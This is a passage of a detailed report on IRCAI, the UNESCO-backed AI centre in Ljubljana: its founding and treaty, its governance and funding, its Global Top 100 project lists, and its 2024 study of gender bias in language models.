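# IRCAI, the UNESCO-Backed International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in Ljubljana

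## How the centre was founded, and who runs and pays for it

The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) is a research and policy centre in Ljubljana, Slovenia. The Slovenian government founded it, and it works under the auspices of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. It aims to use artificial intelligence to advance the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015 and intend to reach by 2030. They range from ending hunger to acting on climate change. The centre publishes the Global Top 100, a recurring list of AI projects that serve the goals. It also writes reports, advises governments and runs programmes with companies and schools.

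The centre is based at the Jožef Stefan Institute, which the government notice *Prime Minister Janez Janša visits the Jožef Stefan Institute* (GOV.SI, 2026) describes as Slovenia's largest research institution. The institute had almost a thousand researchers when the centre opened. In *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in Ljubljana* (GOV.SI, 2020), Gašper Hrastelj of the education ministry's UNESCO office said that Slovenian work on AI goes back to the early 1970s and that the field in Slovenia had about 200 researchers and ten companies.

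IRCAI is a category 2 centre, which means that a member state sets it up and pays for it, and that it is linked to UNESCO's work by agreement. UNESCO neither owns nor runs it, whereas category 1 institutes are part of UNESCO. Under the rules in UNESCO (2016), one or more member states propose a category 2 centre and the Director-General studies whether it is feasible. The Executive Board, a smaller group of member states, then makes a recommendation to the General Conference, which includes all of them. Slovenia had been through the procedure before. According to *IZUM as a UNESCO Regional Centre*, UNESCO granted the same status in 2011 to IZUM, an information science institute in Maribor.

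### From an education congress to a treaty

The idea of an international centre came before the link with UNESCO. Mitja Jermol, who headed the institute's Centre for Knowledge Transfer in Information Technologies and is now IRCAI's deputy head, told GOV.SI that the idea began in 2000 with four enthusiasts. They wanted a centre to attract researchers to Slovenia instead of losing them abroad. The link with UNESCO came through open educational resources, teaching materials that anyone may use and adapt for free.

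In September 2017 Slovenia hosted the second World Congress on Open Educational Resources in Ljubljana. In May 2018 its education ministry adopted a proposal for an AI centre under UNESCO's auspices. Both dates come from *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the auspices of UNESCO* (Council of the European Union, 2019), a note the Slovenian delegation put before other EU governments while seeking their votes. Jermol remembers UNESCO suggesting the centre, whereas the written record starts with Slovenia. Both can be right, because the rules require a member state to make the formal proposal, whoever had the idea.

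UNESCO's leadership replied favourably in November 2018 and asked for more detail. A technical mission assessed the plan's feasibility in January 2019, and the Executive Board considered it in April, at its 206th session. The Board welcomed the plan and recommended that the General Conference approve it, according to the document prepared for the conference, UNESCO (2019). The Slovenian note's statement that the Board "approved" the proposal is therefore slightly too strong.

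According to the Slovenian note, Slovenia planned to create IRCAI by converting Jermol's knowledge-transfer centre, an existing unit at the institute, though later publicity tends to leave this out. UNESCO therefore lent its name largely to an established team with a wider brief, which helps to explain how quickly the centre got going.

The General Conference probably voted on Monday, 25 November 2019. Jožef Stefan Institute's *Ljubljana seat of UNESCO-sponsored global AI research centre*, a dispatch from Paris dated 25 November, and GOV.SI's *UNESCO-backed AI research centre to be built in Slovenia*, the government's announcement from that week, both put the decision on Monday. GOV.SI's *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre* (2020) gives 26 November, but it dates from the following March, and the reports written at the time are better evidence. The vote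 was unanimous, according to IRCAI (2020).

Jernej Pikalo, then Slovenia's education minister, and Moez Chakchouk, a UNESCO assistant director-general, signed the treaty on 5 March 2020. By the end of April the government was describing the centre as fully operational in GOV.SI's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in full swing* (2020), although parliament had not yet ratified the treaty. The National Assembly ratified it on 9 July, by 81 votes to 0 according to The Slovenia's *UNESCO opens Artificial Intelligence center in Ljubljana*. Later that month the centre held a regional consultation on the draft of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a non-binding standard that member states adopted in 2021. The centre was therefore working for UNESCO before the treaty took effect on 1 October 2020, when Slovenia received UNESCO's notice that all the formalities were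 complete.

IRCAI launched publicly at an online event on 29 and 30 March 2021. GOV.SI's *The launch event of IRCAI* (2021) reports more than 1,000 registered participants from over 50 countries. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, said at the event that none of the organisation's many other centres yet dealt with AI. IRCAI had already described itself, in its announcement the previous autumn, as the only category 2 centre with a direct focus on AI.

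That was true for about three years, and IRCAI can still call itself the first. In November 2023 the General Conference gave category 2 status to the International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh, according to Saudi Gazette's *Riyadh's ICAIRE granted UNESCO Category 2 status*. Morocco World News' *Morocco’s Ai Movement-UM6P Receives UNESCO Category II Status in Paris* (2023) reports that it did the same for a Moroccan centre, Ai Movement. The centre's parent university, UM6P, confirms the status in *AI Mouvement Restructures Its Governance to Strengthen Ethical and Sustainable AI*. All three centres took part in a joint session at the 2024 Global AI Summit, according to SecurityInformed.

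### What Slovenia and UNESCO agreed

The treaty, called the 2020 agreement below, is short, with 18 articles. Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list, printed its full English text in the ratification act, *Zakon o ratifikaciji Sporazuma med Vlado Republike Slovenije in Organizacijo Združenih narodov* (2020).

Article 6 contains eight objectives. The centre is to:

- conduct theoretical and applied research on AI and digital technologies;
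- develop open solutions that help to achieve the SDGs;
- support UNESCO's member states on policy, including its legal and ethical side;
- provide training in AI;
- encourage many kinds of participants to share in decisions about AI;
- spread information and AI literacy;
- promote measures to remove gender bias from AI;
- further cooperation between countries, with special emphasis on an AI ecosystem in Africa.

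The article lists eight of the 17 SDGs as a "specific focus": education (goal 4), gender equality (5), decent work and growth (8), industry and innovation (9), reduced inequalities (10), climate action (13), peace and strong institutions (16) and partnerships (17). Hunger and health are not on the list, but the wording does not bar the centre from working on them. None of the centre's eight objectives has a numerical target or a deadline. A single paper would be enough to meet the objective to "conduct research", so judging the centre's performance requires a measure from elsewhere.

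A governing board oversees the centre, and Article 7 requires it to meet at least once a year. UNESCO's Director-General has one seat. Slovenian bodies have five: one each for the government, the National Commission for UNESCO and the Jožef Stefan Institute, and two for the country's universities. Up to three more seats can go to other member states that join the centre's work and ask for a place, so Slovenian bodies hold five of the nine seats even when all are filled. The board approves the centre's programmes, annual work plan and staffing table. It also examines the director's annual reports, independent audits of the accounts, and a self-assessment every two years of the centre's contribution to UNESCO's programme. These documents would be the best evidence of what the centre spends and achieves, but no article requires anyone to publish them.

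The agreement places most of the burden on Slovenia. Under Article 9 Slovenia "shall" provide all the resources the centre needs for its administration and proper functioning. These cover premises and their upkeep, administrative staff and operating funds, which go through an arrangement with the institute. UNESCO promises no money, but under Article 8 it "may" provide technical help, such as its experts' time or a temporary exchange of staff, as far as its own programme and budget allow.

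The centre is also legally separate from UNESCO. Article 4 makes it independent and commits Slovenia to giving it the capacity to sign contracts, go to court and hold property. Under Article 11, UNESCO is not legally responsible for anything the centre does or fails to do. Article 13 still allows the centre to put "under the auspices of UNESCO" after its name and, on conditions that UNESCO's governing bodies set, to use the UNESCO logo on its letterhead, documents and web pages.

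The UNESCO label on the centre's reports and project lists means that UNESCO's member states approved the centre as an institution, after a feasibility study. The Director-General has a representative on its board, and UNESCO may evaluate it at any time. The label does not show that anybody at UNESCO read a report or vetted the projects, because the agreement contains no procedure for reviewing individual pieces of work. It also does not mean that UNESCO paid for the work. Readers can infer about as much about a given publication from the label as they can about a professor's paper from a university's crest, and perhaps less, since the university employs the professor.

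### The renewal of 2026

The agreement's term was six years from its entry into force, so it expired at the start of October 2026 unless the parties renewed it. For a renewal, Article 12 requires UNESCO to evaluate the centre's contribution to UNESCO's strategic objectives, at the expense of Slovenia or the centre. Under the general rules in UNESCO (2016), a review committee then advises the Director-General, who reports to the Executive Board. The Board must approve a renewal before the Director-General can proceed.

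IRCAI reports that it passed its UNESCO evaluation. The agenda for its sixth anniversary, on 18 and 19 May, includes an item on its "Successful UNESCO Evaluation and Renewal as a Category 2 Centre" (IRCAI, 2026). In IRCAI's later write-up (IRCAI, 2026), Leon Cizelj, the director of the Jožef Stefan Institute, says the UNESCO status has been extended for another eight years, and Jermol refers to a "renewed mandate".

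The evaluation, an Executive Board decision on the centre and the text of a new agreement do not appear to be public. Iceland's category 2 centre, GRÓ, published more about its renewal. GRÓ (2026) announced in February that its minister had signed an agreement for 2026 to 2034, named the consultancy that carried out the external evaluation for UNESCO, and described what the evaluation covered.

The renewal is still very likely real. Cizelj runs the host institute and made his remark at an event that Slovenia's foreign minister also addressed. A UNESCO assistant director-general, Mariya Gabriel, sent a video address for the second day. GRÓ's new term is also eight years long. IRCAI's *News* page still used UNESCO's name in November 2026, after the old term had ended. But outsiders cannot check which results the evaluators counted, what they criticised, or whether UNESCO attached conditions.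 That is a real loss because the centre's objectives contain no targets, and only the evaluation required someone other than the centre to judge its work as a whole.

### Who runs the centre

John Shawe-Taylor has led IRCAI since its early days and still did in late 2026. His title is "Head of IRCAI" on the centre's staff page, *Team*, and "director" in the anniversary programme. He is a British computer scientist who spent much of his career at University College London, where he was a professor of computational statistics and machine learning and, for some years, head of the computer science department. He is best known for his work on support vector machines, which sort examples into two classes by finding the boundary with the widest possible margin between them. He helped develop the theory of why a wide margin makes errors on new examples less likely. With Nello Cristianini, he wrote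 two standard textbooks on support vector machines and on kernels, the functions that let the method draw curved boundaries.

Jermol, the deputy head, links the centre to the unit it grew out of. Davor Orlić is chief operations officer and presented the work on AI entrepreneurship at the anniversary. João Pita Costa heads research. Wayne Holmes holds a UNESCO Chair in the ethics of AI and education, a separate post that began in 2025 with Seoul National University as its partner.

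International committees are supposed to give the centre scientific advice. IRCAI's *Programmes* page lists them as "International AI Scientific Program Committees" but does not name their members. At its launch in 2021, the centre presented AI tools for the SDGs that it had developed with the committees' support. It is unclear how often the committees meet or whether they can reject a project.

The centre's remit has grown since it was founded. In March 2020 Jermol described two lines of work: research on AI in its wider social setting and the use of AI to address global problems. By May 2026 the centre had six "pillars", including an AI academy, policy work, entrepreneurship and digital platforms.

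### Staff, money and the institute

At the time of the signing, the Jožef Stefan Institute was to host the centre at first, and the centre was to operate independently after roughly two years, according to GOV.SI's *Hosting UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Centre the greatest achievement of Slovenian science* (2020). The Slovenia Times' *Artificial intelligence research centre kicking into action* attributed the forecast to Jermol and added that the centre would shortly become a legal person.

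More than six years later, the centre is still at the Jožef Stefan Institute and shares its street address. The institute's web page for the centre, *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the Auspices of UNESCO*, lists Shawe-Taylor as head and gives a telephone number for the secretariat. The national research database has an entry for the centre among research groups, COBISS's *Mednarodni raziskovalni center za umetno inteligenco*, with data from August 2026. A news item from the centre about an EU grant places it "within the AI department", and at the anniversary Cizelj called it part of the institute's research environment. Any one of these could be an old habit or a loose phrase, but together they leave little doubt that the centre works as a unit of the institute. It is less certain whether the centre also has its own legal personality, as the press expected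 in 2020, and none of this evidence suggests that it does.

The centre can stay at the institute without breaching the 2020 agreement. The independence the treaty guarantees is from UNESCO. The treaty's title places the centre "at the Jožef Stefan Institute", and Article 9 routes the state's money through the institute. The arrangement also gives a small group an established employer, a payroll and colleagues in the same field. But outsiders have trouble telling where the centre's work stops and the institute's begins.

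The centre's team page listed 23 people in November 2026, including one on leave, and 22 of them had e-mail addresses at the institute. The list covers research, project management, design, video production and IT support. It doesn't give working hours, so it doesn't show that the centre has 23 full-time posts. Some staff may well divide their time between the centre and other work at the institute.

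Not even a rough figure is available for the centre's budget. The agreement obliges Slovenia to cover the centre's administration and functioning but sets no amount. In its November 2020 announcement, the centre described itself as "partially directly funded" by the Slovenian state but did not give the share. The most likely explanation, consistent with both statements, is that the state pays for the basic operation while grants, including the European Union's, pay for particular projects. Without published accounts, outsiders cannot tell how large either part is.

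## The Global Top 100 lists: how projects are chosen and what a place on the list shows

The centre has published three Global Top 100 lists, for 2021, 2022 and 2025. Each list rates its projects as outstanding, excellent, promising or early stage. All three are in one database on IRCAI's website, with a short page for each project.

### From application to rating

Each edition starts with an open call. Start-ups, established companies, public agencies, universities and charities can apply with anything from a prototype to a finished product. IRCAI accepts nominations from outsiders and from a project's own team. NASA Harvest, a farming programme that uses satellite data, earned an outstanding rating in 2021. The head of its Africa work had nominated it, according to the University of Maryland's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence Top 100*.

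Applicants describe their own projects. The published part of each application gives the organisation's name and country, the SDGs it claims to serve, a description of the tool, links to code and research, and a list of needs such as funding or customers. It has no field for measured results. The centre's reports discuss applicants' answers about ethics, so it must collect them, but it does not publish them.

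The reviewers come from the centre's scientific committees, the editorial board of its journal and its Business and Impact Council. In *IRCAI Global Top 100 Report 2021*, Evans, Preziuso and Orlic thank 43 people by name for feedback on the call, the selection and the report. In *IRCAI Global Top 100 Report 2022*, Clarke De la Cerda, Evans and colleagues (2023) thank 56. Both lists include Shawe-Taylor and Jermol, but neither shows who scored which project. In the call for 2025, IRCAI promised a panel of international experts and industry leaders but did not name them.

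Orlic and Polajnar (2026), in *Top 100 2025*, group the current criteria under four headings:

- AI and science: how central AI is to the project, with a proof of concept or a research paper to support it;
- SDGs: the project's effect on the goals, as measured by indicators, or its ability to improve such indicators;
- business: whether there is a market need, whether the product can sustain itself, and who is on the team;
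- ethics: transparency, privacy, accountability and the environmental cost of the model.

In 2021 the reviewers set the bands by combining each project's score on the criteria with its technical and commercial maturity. An early-stage rating can therefore mean that a project is weak or only that it is young.

The centre has not published the scores or the thresholds between bands. The closest substitute is a consultant's draft review of the 2021 selection, IRCAI's *SDG Innovation Framework* (2022). The consultant saw "room for improvement" and noted that the questionnaire did not quite match the measures reviewers used for scoring. He proposed eight criteria and a scale from 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 meaning early stage, 3 promising, and 4 and 5 outstanding. He also proposed that reviewers look for documents showing a project's results. The draft still has gaps marked for completion.

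Orlic and Polajnar write that the 2025 reviewers used a revised framework that gave more weight to transparency, accountability, how well a project would transfer to other settings, and how it measures progress on the SDGs. The centre kept its four headings and four bands. There is no public record of whether it also adopted the consultant's demand for documented results. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, is more open about at least the first stage of its own competition for AI start-ups. Its *Identifying and scaling AI startups for SDGs* prints the screening questions, including whether the company is registered and operating.

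Selected projects receive a certificate, a digital badge, a place in the centre's report and publicity through its network. The centre also promises the ten best a slot at an international event, and offers the more advanced projects introductions to companies, public bodies and foundations. The benefits do not include a cash prize. IRCAI (2025) scheduled the introductions for October 2025 to March 2026, but the centre extended the application deadline from 1 October to 15 November and did not publish the results until February. No outcome of the introductions appears to be public.

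### Three editions, not four

The centre called the 2025 list its third edition, and the database has no entries for 2023 or 2024. On 29 November 2023, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) announced a Top 100 place for OSDG, its tool for sorting texts by SDG, in *OSDG Initiative Recognized in Top 100 AI Projects* (2023). OSDG was already on the 2022 list, so the announcement does not indicate a separate 2023 edition. UNDP described the award as annual, as do Orlic and Polajnar, but there were only three editions in five years.

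| | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | | | |
| Countries | 33 | 45 | over 30 |
| Projects listed | 100 | 99 | 86 |
| Outstanding | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 14 (16%) |
| Excellent | 13 (13%) | 20 (20%) | 36 (42%) |
| Promising | 53 (53%) | 21 (21%) | 17 (20%) |
| Early stage | 24 (24%) | 48 (48%) | 19 (22%) |
| Criteria | Role of AI, effect on SDGs, implementation, ethics | AI and science, SDGs, business, ethics | As in 2022, with more weight on transparency, accountability, transfer and measurement |

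The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the centre's call reports, and those for 2025 come from a count of the entries in its online database. IRCAI's *Top 100* (2026), which announced the results on 10 February 2026, refers to 100 projects, 14 more than the database count.

The share of early-stage projects doubled between 2021 and 2022, although Clarke De la Cerda and colleagues described a marked improvement in quality and a preface by Orlic praised the cohort's "great maturity". By 2025, more than half of the entries were in the top two bands, up from 23% in 2021. The projects may have improved, as the centre believes, or the reviewers may have become more generous. Readers cannot distinguish between these explanations without the scores, so an "excellent" rating in 2022 cannot safely be compared with one in 2025.

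Some of the centre's other statistics also need to be read carefully. It announced in 2025 that women led 38% of the projects selected in 2022, but in the body of the 2022 report, 38% is the share of women among the founding members of all the projects. For 2021, Evans and colleagues found women in the leadership of only about 17% of the projects for which they had the information.

### How hard it is to get on the list

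The row for applications is empty because the centre has published no total for any edition, but the percentages in its reports suggest one. Evans and colleagues report that 38.2% of submissions address health, 29.1% education, 20.9% gender equality and 10.9% hunger. These shares correspond to 42, 32, 23 and 12 submissions out of 110, and no smaller total fits all four. Clarke De la Cerda and colleagues group the 2022 submissions by the number of SDGs claimed for each, and the groups make up 22.7%, 23.6%, 13.6% and 40% of the total. Those shares correspond to 25, 26, 15 and 44 projects, again totalling 110.

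If these are shares of everything submitted, about nine in ten applicants got a place. But the authors may have counted the entries on the website and loosely called them submissions, in which case nobody outside the centre knows how many applicants it turned down. The database has 108 entries for 2021, eight more than the report.

Low selectivity still looks more likely. Ethics was a criterion in both years, yet Evans and colleagues found that relatively few projects gave a substantive account of privacy, transparency or accountability, and the 2022 report describes applicants' knowledge of ethics as "relatively rudimentary". A centre with many more applicants than places could have rejected the weakest of these. IRCAI also extended the deadline in 2022, to 30 November according to BOKU's *UNESCO* (2022), and again in 2025. Organisers with many applications seldom need to do this.

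Orlic and Polajnar report more proposals for 2025 than before. If that means more than 110, the 86 entries in the database represent fewer than four in five applicants, which would make this edition somewhat stricter than earlier ones. In all three editions, a project's rating band is more informative than its inclusion on the list. By the same calculation, about one applicant in eleven earned an outstanding rating in 2021 and 2022.

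### What the 2025 projects do, and how well they document it

The outstanding projects of 2025 use AI for very different purposes. Ishara AI, from Kenya, translates between Kenyan Sign Language, text and speech so that Deaf and hearing people can communicate. Cetus, from Canada, finds and classifies whales in satellite images to help conservationists monitor them worldwide. Other projects include an AI assistant from Germany that monitors factory machines for signs of trouble and a platform from Nigeria that writes science lessons in indigenous languages.

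Child Growth Monitor is a phone app from Welthungerhilfe, a German aid organisation. A health worker records a short video of a child between 6 and 59 months old. Neural networks estimate how far each point in the picture is from the camera and use these distances to derive the child's body measurements. The app then compares the child with the World Health Organization's growth charts to detect stunting (too short for their age) and wasting (too thin for their height). It is meant to replace scales, height boards and measuring tapes, which are awkward to carry and easy to misread. The mobile industry's association gave the project a grant in 2019, according to GSMA (2022).

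IRCAI's entry for the app, *Child Growth Monitor*, cites five research papers. Three evaluate a handheld 3D imaging system, one surveys portable measuring devices and one examines how random error affects diagnosis. None has the app's name in its title. The papers show that researchers take this kind of measurement seriously, but the entry alone does not show how often this app gets a child's height wrong.

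M-Situ, another Kenyan project, places solar-powered sensors in forests, each covering a radius of one to three kilometres. Software detects the sound of chainsaws and signs of wildfire or charcoal burning in the air, then sends rangers a text message within ten seconds. IRCAI's *Top 100 Outstanding Projects 2025* (2026) reports 24% fewer logging incidents in the Ngong Forest pilot than in the same period a year earlier, and calls the project "compelling proof" that affordable AI can protect threatened ecosystems.

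The evidence for the reduction at Ngong is thin. Active Sustainability's *Can AI “Made In Africa” help Kenya fight deforestation?* puts it at 47%. This figure and the one above may cover different periods, but neither comes with the number of incidents behind it. There is also no comparison with a similar forest without sensors, so a change in patrols or timber prices could account for part of the fall. The research cited in IRCAI's *M-Situ* includes Kenya Forest Service reports, without links, and the company's own competition entry, MIT Solve's *M-Situ*. The centre's April 2026 profile lists the project as "Deployed, commercially active", but Africa Solutions Media Hub (2026) reported in August that M-Situ was still in pilots at Ngong and one other site.

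M-Situ may work, but the centre's rating adds little evidence beyond the company's own claims. The centre's accounts of the process mention no visits, interviews with users or outside tests. The 2021 team did talk to many founders, and in 2022 about a quarter of applicants shared a link to their code, which reviewers could inspect. Such checks can establish that a tool exists and perhaps that it runs, but not that it reduced tree felling.

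The centre also reuses what applicants write. Its directory of AI tools for courts and public bodies has a page on *Climate Policy Radar* that cites the Top 100 as its source. The cited description was written by the project itself.

### Climate Policy Radar, from excellent to outstanding

Climate Policy Radar, a British non-profit, collects climate laws, policies and court cases from around the world and uses language-processing models to make them searchable. It applied in 2022 and 2025, and both entries are public, so readers can see what changed under each criterion.

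On AI and science, Climate Policy Radar already had a working application and open code in 2022, but most of its listed publications had not yet come out. IRCAI's page for that year lists two UN reports, one of them forthcoming, and two unfinished papers. By 2025 the project could cite three journal articles co-written by its policy officer and more than 100 citations of a climate law database that it powers (listed in IRCAI's *Climate Policy Radar*).

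It claimed ten SDGs in 2022, including health and gender equality, and four in 2025: industry and innovation, climate action, strong institutions, and partnerships. The 2025 list is more believable. Clarke De la Cerda and colleagues consider claiming four or more goals a possible sign of "shoe-horning", their term for attaching goals to a project after the fact.

The organisation had also grown. In 2025 it added more than 15,000 litigation documents with the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law and launched a search tool with the four largest multilateral climate funds, according to Arizona State University's *From Complexity to Clarity* (2026). Those partnerships would count under business. Its ethics answers are not public for either year.

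The higher rating is easy to defend, although the reviewers have not published their reasons and any one of these changes might have been decisive. The entry shows that researchers use the database. It is much harder to show whether any government has written a better climate law because of it, and the application does not address this. The centre also made an error in the 2022 report, crediting the project to a different organisation, Data Science Nigeria.

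### What happens to projects later

Nobody appears to have systematically tracked which listed projects survived, grew or helped anyone. The closest substitute is data on repeat applicants. In 2022, 17% of applicants had also applied the year before.

Several projects received higher ratings in later editions. Briink, a German tool for analysing companies' sustainability documents, went from promising to excellent to outstanding over the three editions. MALENA, which the International Finance Corporation uses to analyse investment risks, rose from promising to outstanding in a year. An Estonian project to automate investment promotion has been on all three lists, but was rated early stage each time.

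Other projects were rated lower in 2022 than in 2021. Amy.app, an education tool from New Zealand, dropped from excellent to early stage, and the Estonian product Bitskout dropped from promising to early stage. A product does not normally become less mature in a year. The new business criterion may explain the drops, or different reviewers may have disagreed. Either way, a one-band difference between two projects is weak evidence that one is better.

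### Partners on the list

Zindi, a platform for data science competitions with more than 90,000 learners in Africa and elsewhere, received an outstanding rating and one of seven special mentions in 2025. It is also a partner of the centre, and the two have run a challenge together. The results announcement does not mention the partnership. Neither the call nor the press document contains a rule on conflicts of interest or says whether reviewers connected to an applicant step aside.

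Zindi's size and record may well justify the rating, but a reader cannot tell whether the people who judged it also work with it. The centre could have disclosed this in one line. The same information is missing for projects from Slovenia, the host country. All four Slovenian entries in 2025 are in the top two bands, compared with 58% of entries overall. That could easily be luck, since four entries drawn at random would all fall in those bands about one time in nine.

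### The case for visibility

The centre argued in its announcement of the first edition, IRCAI's *Top 100*, and again in 2026, that good projects outside the main markets go unnoticed and that a list with an international name can help them. It does not present the list mainly as a test of impact. Applicants seem to agree that they need the attention, since 72% of them asked for public exposure in 2022, almost as many as asked for funding.

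The record partly supports this. Africa's share of submissions rose from about 6% in 2021 to 23% in 2022, and African countries account for 23 of the 86 entries in 2025, including four of the outstanding ones. A small team in Nairobi or Lagos has few other ways to appear beside NASA. But the lists also include NASA, UNDP and the International Finance Corporation, which hardly need the help, and Europe and North America supplied about three-quarters of the submissions in the first year.

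Listed projects mostly describe the benefit as recognition. Climate Policy Radar announced its "excellent" rating on its website. A Dutch university group, UCDS (2022), called a place in "UNESCO's TOP 100" a "true acknowledgment" of the work of the Civic AI Lab, which was rated "early stage". UNDP called the award prestigious but didn't mention OSDG's rating. This recognition may help projects attract funders, but none of the three accounts mentions a grant, customer or government contract that came from the list. Joseph Nguthiru of M-Situ credited improvements to his devices to 5 million Kenyan shillings and mentoring from a different competition, the Young Innovators Challenge.

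## The study of gender bias in language models, and advice to governments

The centre's best-known research is *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (Van Niekerk et al., 2024), a 20-page brief on how AI systems write about women. The centre and UNESCO released it for International Women's Day in March 2024. Van Niekerk and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2, all large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

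UNESCO is a corporate author of the brief, so it endorses this publication more strongly than the words "under the auspices of UNESCO" usually imply. The centre still seems to have led the work. GCG, a research organisation whose founder, Rachel Adams, contributed, says the centre "spearheaded" it. The education magazine Tech & Learning names Leona Verdadero, a UNESCO specialist in digital policies, as the author. Verdadero was more likely UNESCO's spokeswoman for the study, since the library record lists van Niekerk first.

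### The three kinds of test

The first test measured which words the models linked with men's and women's names. They linked women's names with "home", "family" and "children", and men's names with "executive", "salary" and "career", as Verdadero explained in Tech & Learning's *UN Research Sheds Light On AI Bias*. These are standard words from the implicit association test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair names with words about work or family. Language models have no reaction times, so researchers compare how strongly a model links each name with each group of words. A model without this bias would link "salary" equally strongly with women's and men's names.

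The second test measured regard, the social standing that a sentence gives the person in it. Regard is different from mood, since "She was delighted to be a servant again" is cheerful but gives the woman low standing.

One of the prompts was "a gay person is ___". The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sentence and repeats until the sentence is finished. The choice is partly random, so the same prompt can give different sentences. Researchers then count how many of the sentences are negative about the person. For this prompt, 70% of Llama 2's sentences and 60% of GPT-2's were negative.

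Tech & Learning does not report how many sentences these percentages are based on. With 50 per model, the difference would be 35 negative sentences against 30, which could easily be chance, but with 1,000 per model it would almost certainly be real. The magazine also gives no result for a control prompt such as "a straight person is ___". A model that produces hostile sentences about everyone would score badly on the first prompt without being biased against gay people in particular. Even so, 60% or 70% is a lot of hostile text for such a neutral opening.

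In the third test, the researchers looked at how varied the models' texts were for people of different genders and cultures. They asked the models what British and Zulu people do for a living. The models described British men as doctors, bank clerks and teachers, but Zulu men more often as gardeners and security guards. A fifth of the texts about Zulu women described them as domestic servants. Across the study, the models often cast women as prostitutes, cooks or servants, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI tools generate sexist content, warns UN* (2024).

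### What the tests can show

The tests show that the three models treated men and women differently when nothing in the prompt gave a reason to. The size of the bias is harder to determine because it depends on what an unbiased model would write.

Domestic work is a common job for Black women in South Africa, so a model that often describes Zulu women as servants could be reflecting the labour market fairly accurately. The result is clearly biased if the standard is equal treatment, but judging its accuracy would require comparing the model's output with employment statistics. The study's comparison also mixes ethnicity with nationality and national wealth, so it cannot show which of these affected the output.

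Equal treatment is still the better standard for many uses. A teacher who asks for ten stories about Zulu women does not want two of them to be about maids to match census figures. In *New Report Highlights Urgent Need for Addressing Gender Bias in AI Systems* (2024), IRCAI also expressed concern about systems that help make decisions, where a stereotype could deprive someone of a job. The tests measured what the models wrote and did not involve such decisions.

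Another complication is that the three models were different kinds of product. GPT-2, from 2019, is a base model, which only continues the text it receives. If insults often follow a phrase on the web, they will often follow it in the model's output too. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers to hold a conversation and avoid offensive replies. Meta released Llama 2 in both forms. The abstract groups it with GPT-2 as a "foundational" model, which suggests that the researchers used the base form.

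A base model normally finishes half-written sentences, but few people use a chatbot that way. The results for GPT-2, and probably those for Llama 2, therefore describe the base models from which developers build products. They are a poor guide to what ordinary chatbot users saw in 2024.

GPT-3.5 was less biased than the other two, though Verdadero said that it still showed bias, "especially against women and girls". Its conversational training could have helped, but GPT-3.5 was also far larger than GPT-2 and trained on different text, and either of those differences could have helped too. Comparing the two forms of Llama 2 would have been a cleaner test of conversational training. Being larger and newer was evidently not enough on its own, because Llama 2 came out four years after GPT-2 and did worse on the prompt about gay people.

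Verdadero defended testing older models by saying that small companies, often in developing countries, build on them because they are open. That was a good reason to include Llama 2, which was less than a year old, but a weaker one to include GPT-2, which was already five. The authors also praised the two open models for their openness, which lets outsiders examine them. This left a trade-off, since the least biased of the three models was the closed one.

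The centre recommended more transparent algorithms, fairer collection of training data, and research by companies into how AI affects different groups. These proposals are sensible, but the experiments only measured the bias and did not test any remedy, so they do not show which proposal would reduce it most.

### Gender bias in newer models

Developers have long since replaced all three models, so the percentages are now history. Researchers still found gender stereotypes in newer ones in 2025.

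*Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) covers two newer open models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. Its method searches a model's free writing for ideas attached to a group, so researchers do not have to choose the stereotypes beforehand. The models' associations for women and men differed by setting, and those for men were most numerous in scenes about law and policy. The results also changed when a story had two characters instead of one. Testing with only one type of prompt, such as an unfinished sentence, can therefore miss part of a model's bias or exaggerate it.

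For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), researchers had GPT-4, Llama and other models write sentences for a standard language exercise. Given a description of a scene, the writer must produce one statement that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that might or might not be true. Stereotypes about gender seemed stronger in these texts than those about race or ethnicity. When the description contained words that refer to women, the models often wrote about men, suits, football and business. They probably used these words for the contradictions, as if a business meeting were the opposite of a scene with a woman in it. The researchers say only that the pattern "might" demonstrate a gender bias.

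Both studies suggest that gender bias persisted in models newer than those the centre tested. Neither covers the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the bias in those is uncertain.

In June 2026, UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, warned that AI was still reproducing old gender stereotypes. It said these stereotypes amplify online abuse and leave women out of decisions about the digital future (UN Geneva, *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, 2026).

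The brief's visible influence is on this kind of UN advocacy. UNDP's *AI, gender bias and development* repeats the finding about "home", "family" and "children" and attributes it to "a 2024 UNESCO study" without naming the centre. No law or national strategy appears to rely on the brief.

### The UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD observatory

The centre more plausibly affected policy through its work on the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. According to IRCAI's *AI and Ethics*, the centre hosted one regional consultation on the draft, prepared the report on that consultation, and helped to combine the comments from other regions. A group of experts appointed by UNESCO wrote the draft.

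Combining comments can give an organisation influence, because drafters who receive many submissions depend on the summary. But the adopted text does not link its clauses to particular consultations, so readers cannot tell whether the centre's work changed any of them. Still, this is the only case in which the centre's policy work contributed directly to a document that UNESCO's member states adopted.

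UNESCO later asked the centre to support an expert group on putting the Recommendation into practice. The centre also helped the German, Dutch and Slovenian commissions for UNESCO publish a brochure on the Recommendation in English and German, and in 2023 released the brochure's design file to the public.

The centre's role in the OECD AI Policy Observatory is less clear. The observatory is a website where the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collects national AI policies and data. In April 2020 GOV.SI credited the centre and the Jožef Stefan Institute's AI laboratory with developing it. But the OECD launched the site in February 2020, a week before Slovenia and UNESCO signed the treaty that set up the centre, so the institute's existing team must have done the early work. "Developed" also seems too generous, because the OECD runs the site and the Slovenian contribution was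 probably data and analysis. Governments do consult the observatory, but the laboratory deserves at least as much of the credit as the centre.

### Reports on Georgia and on older people

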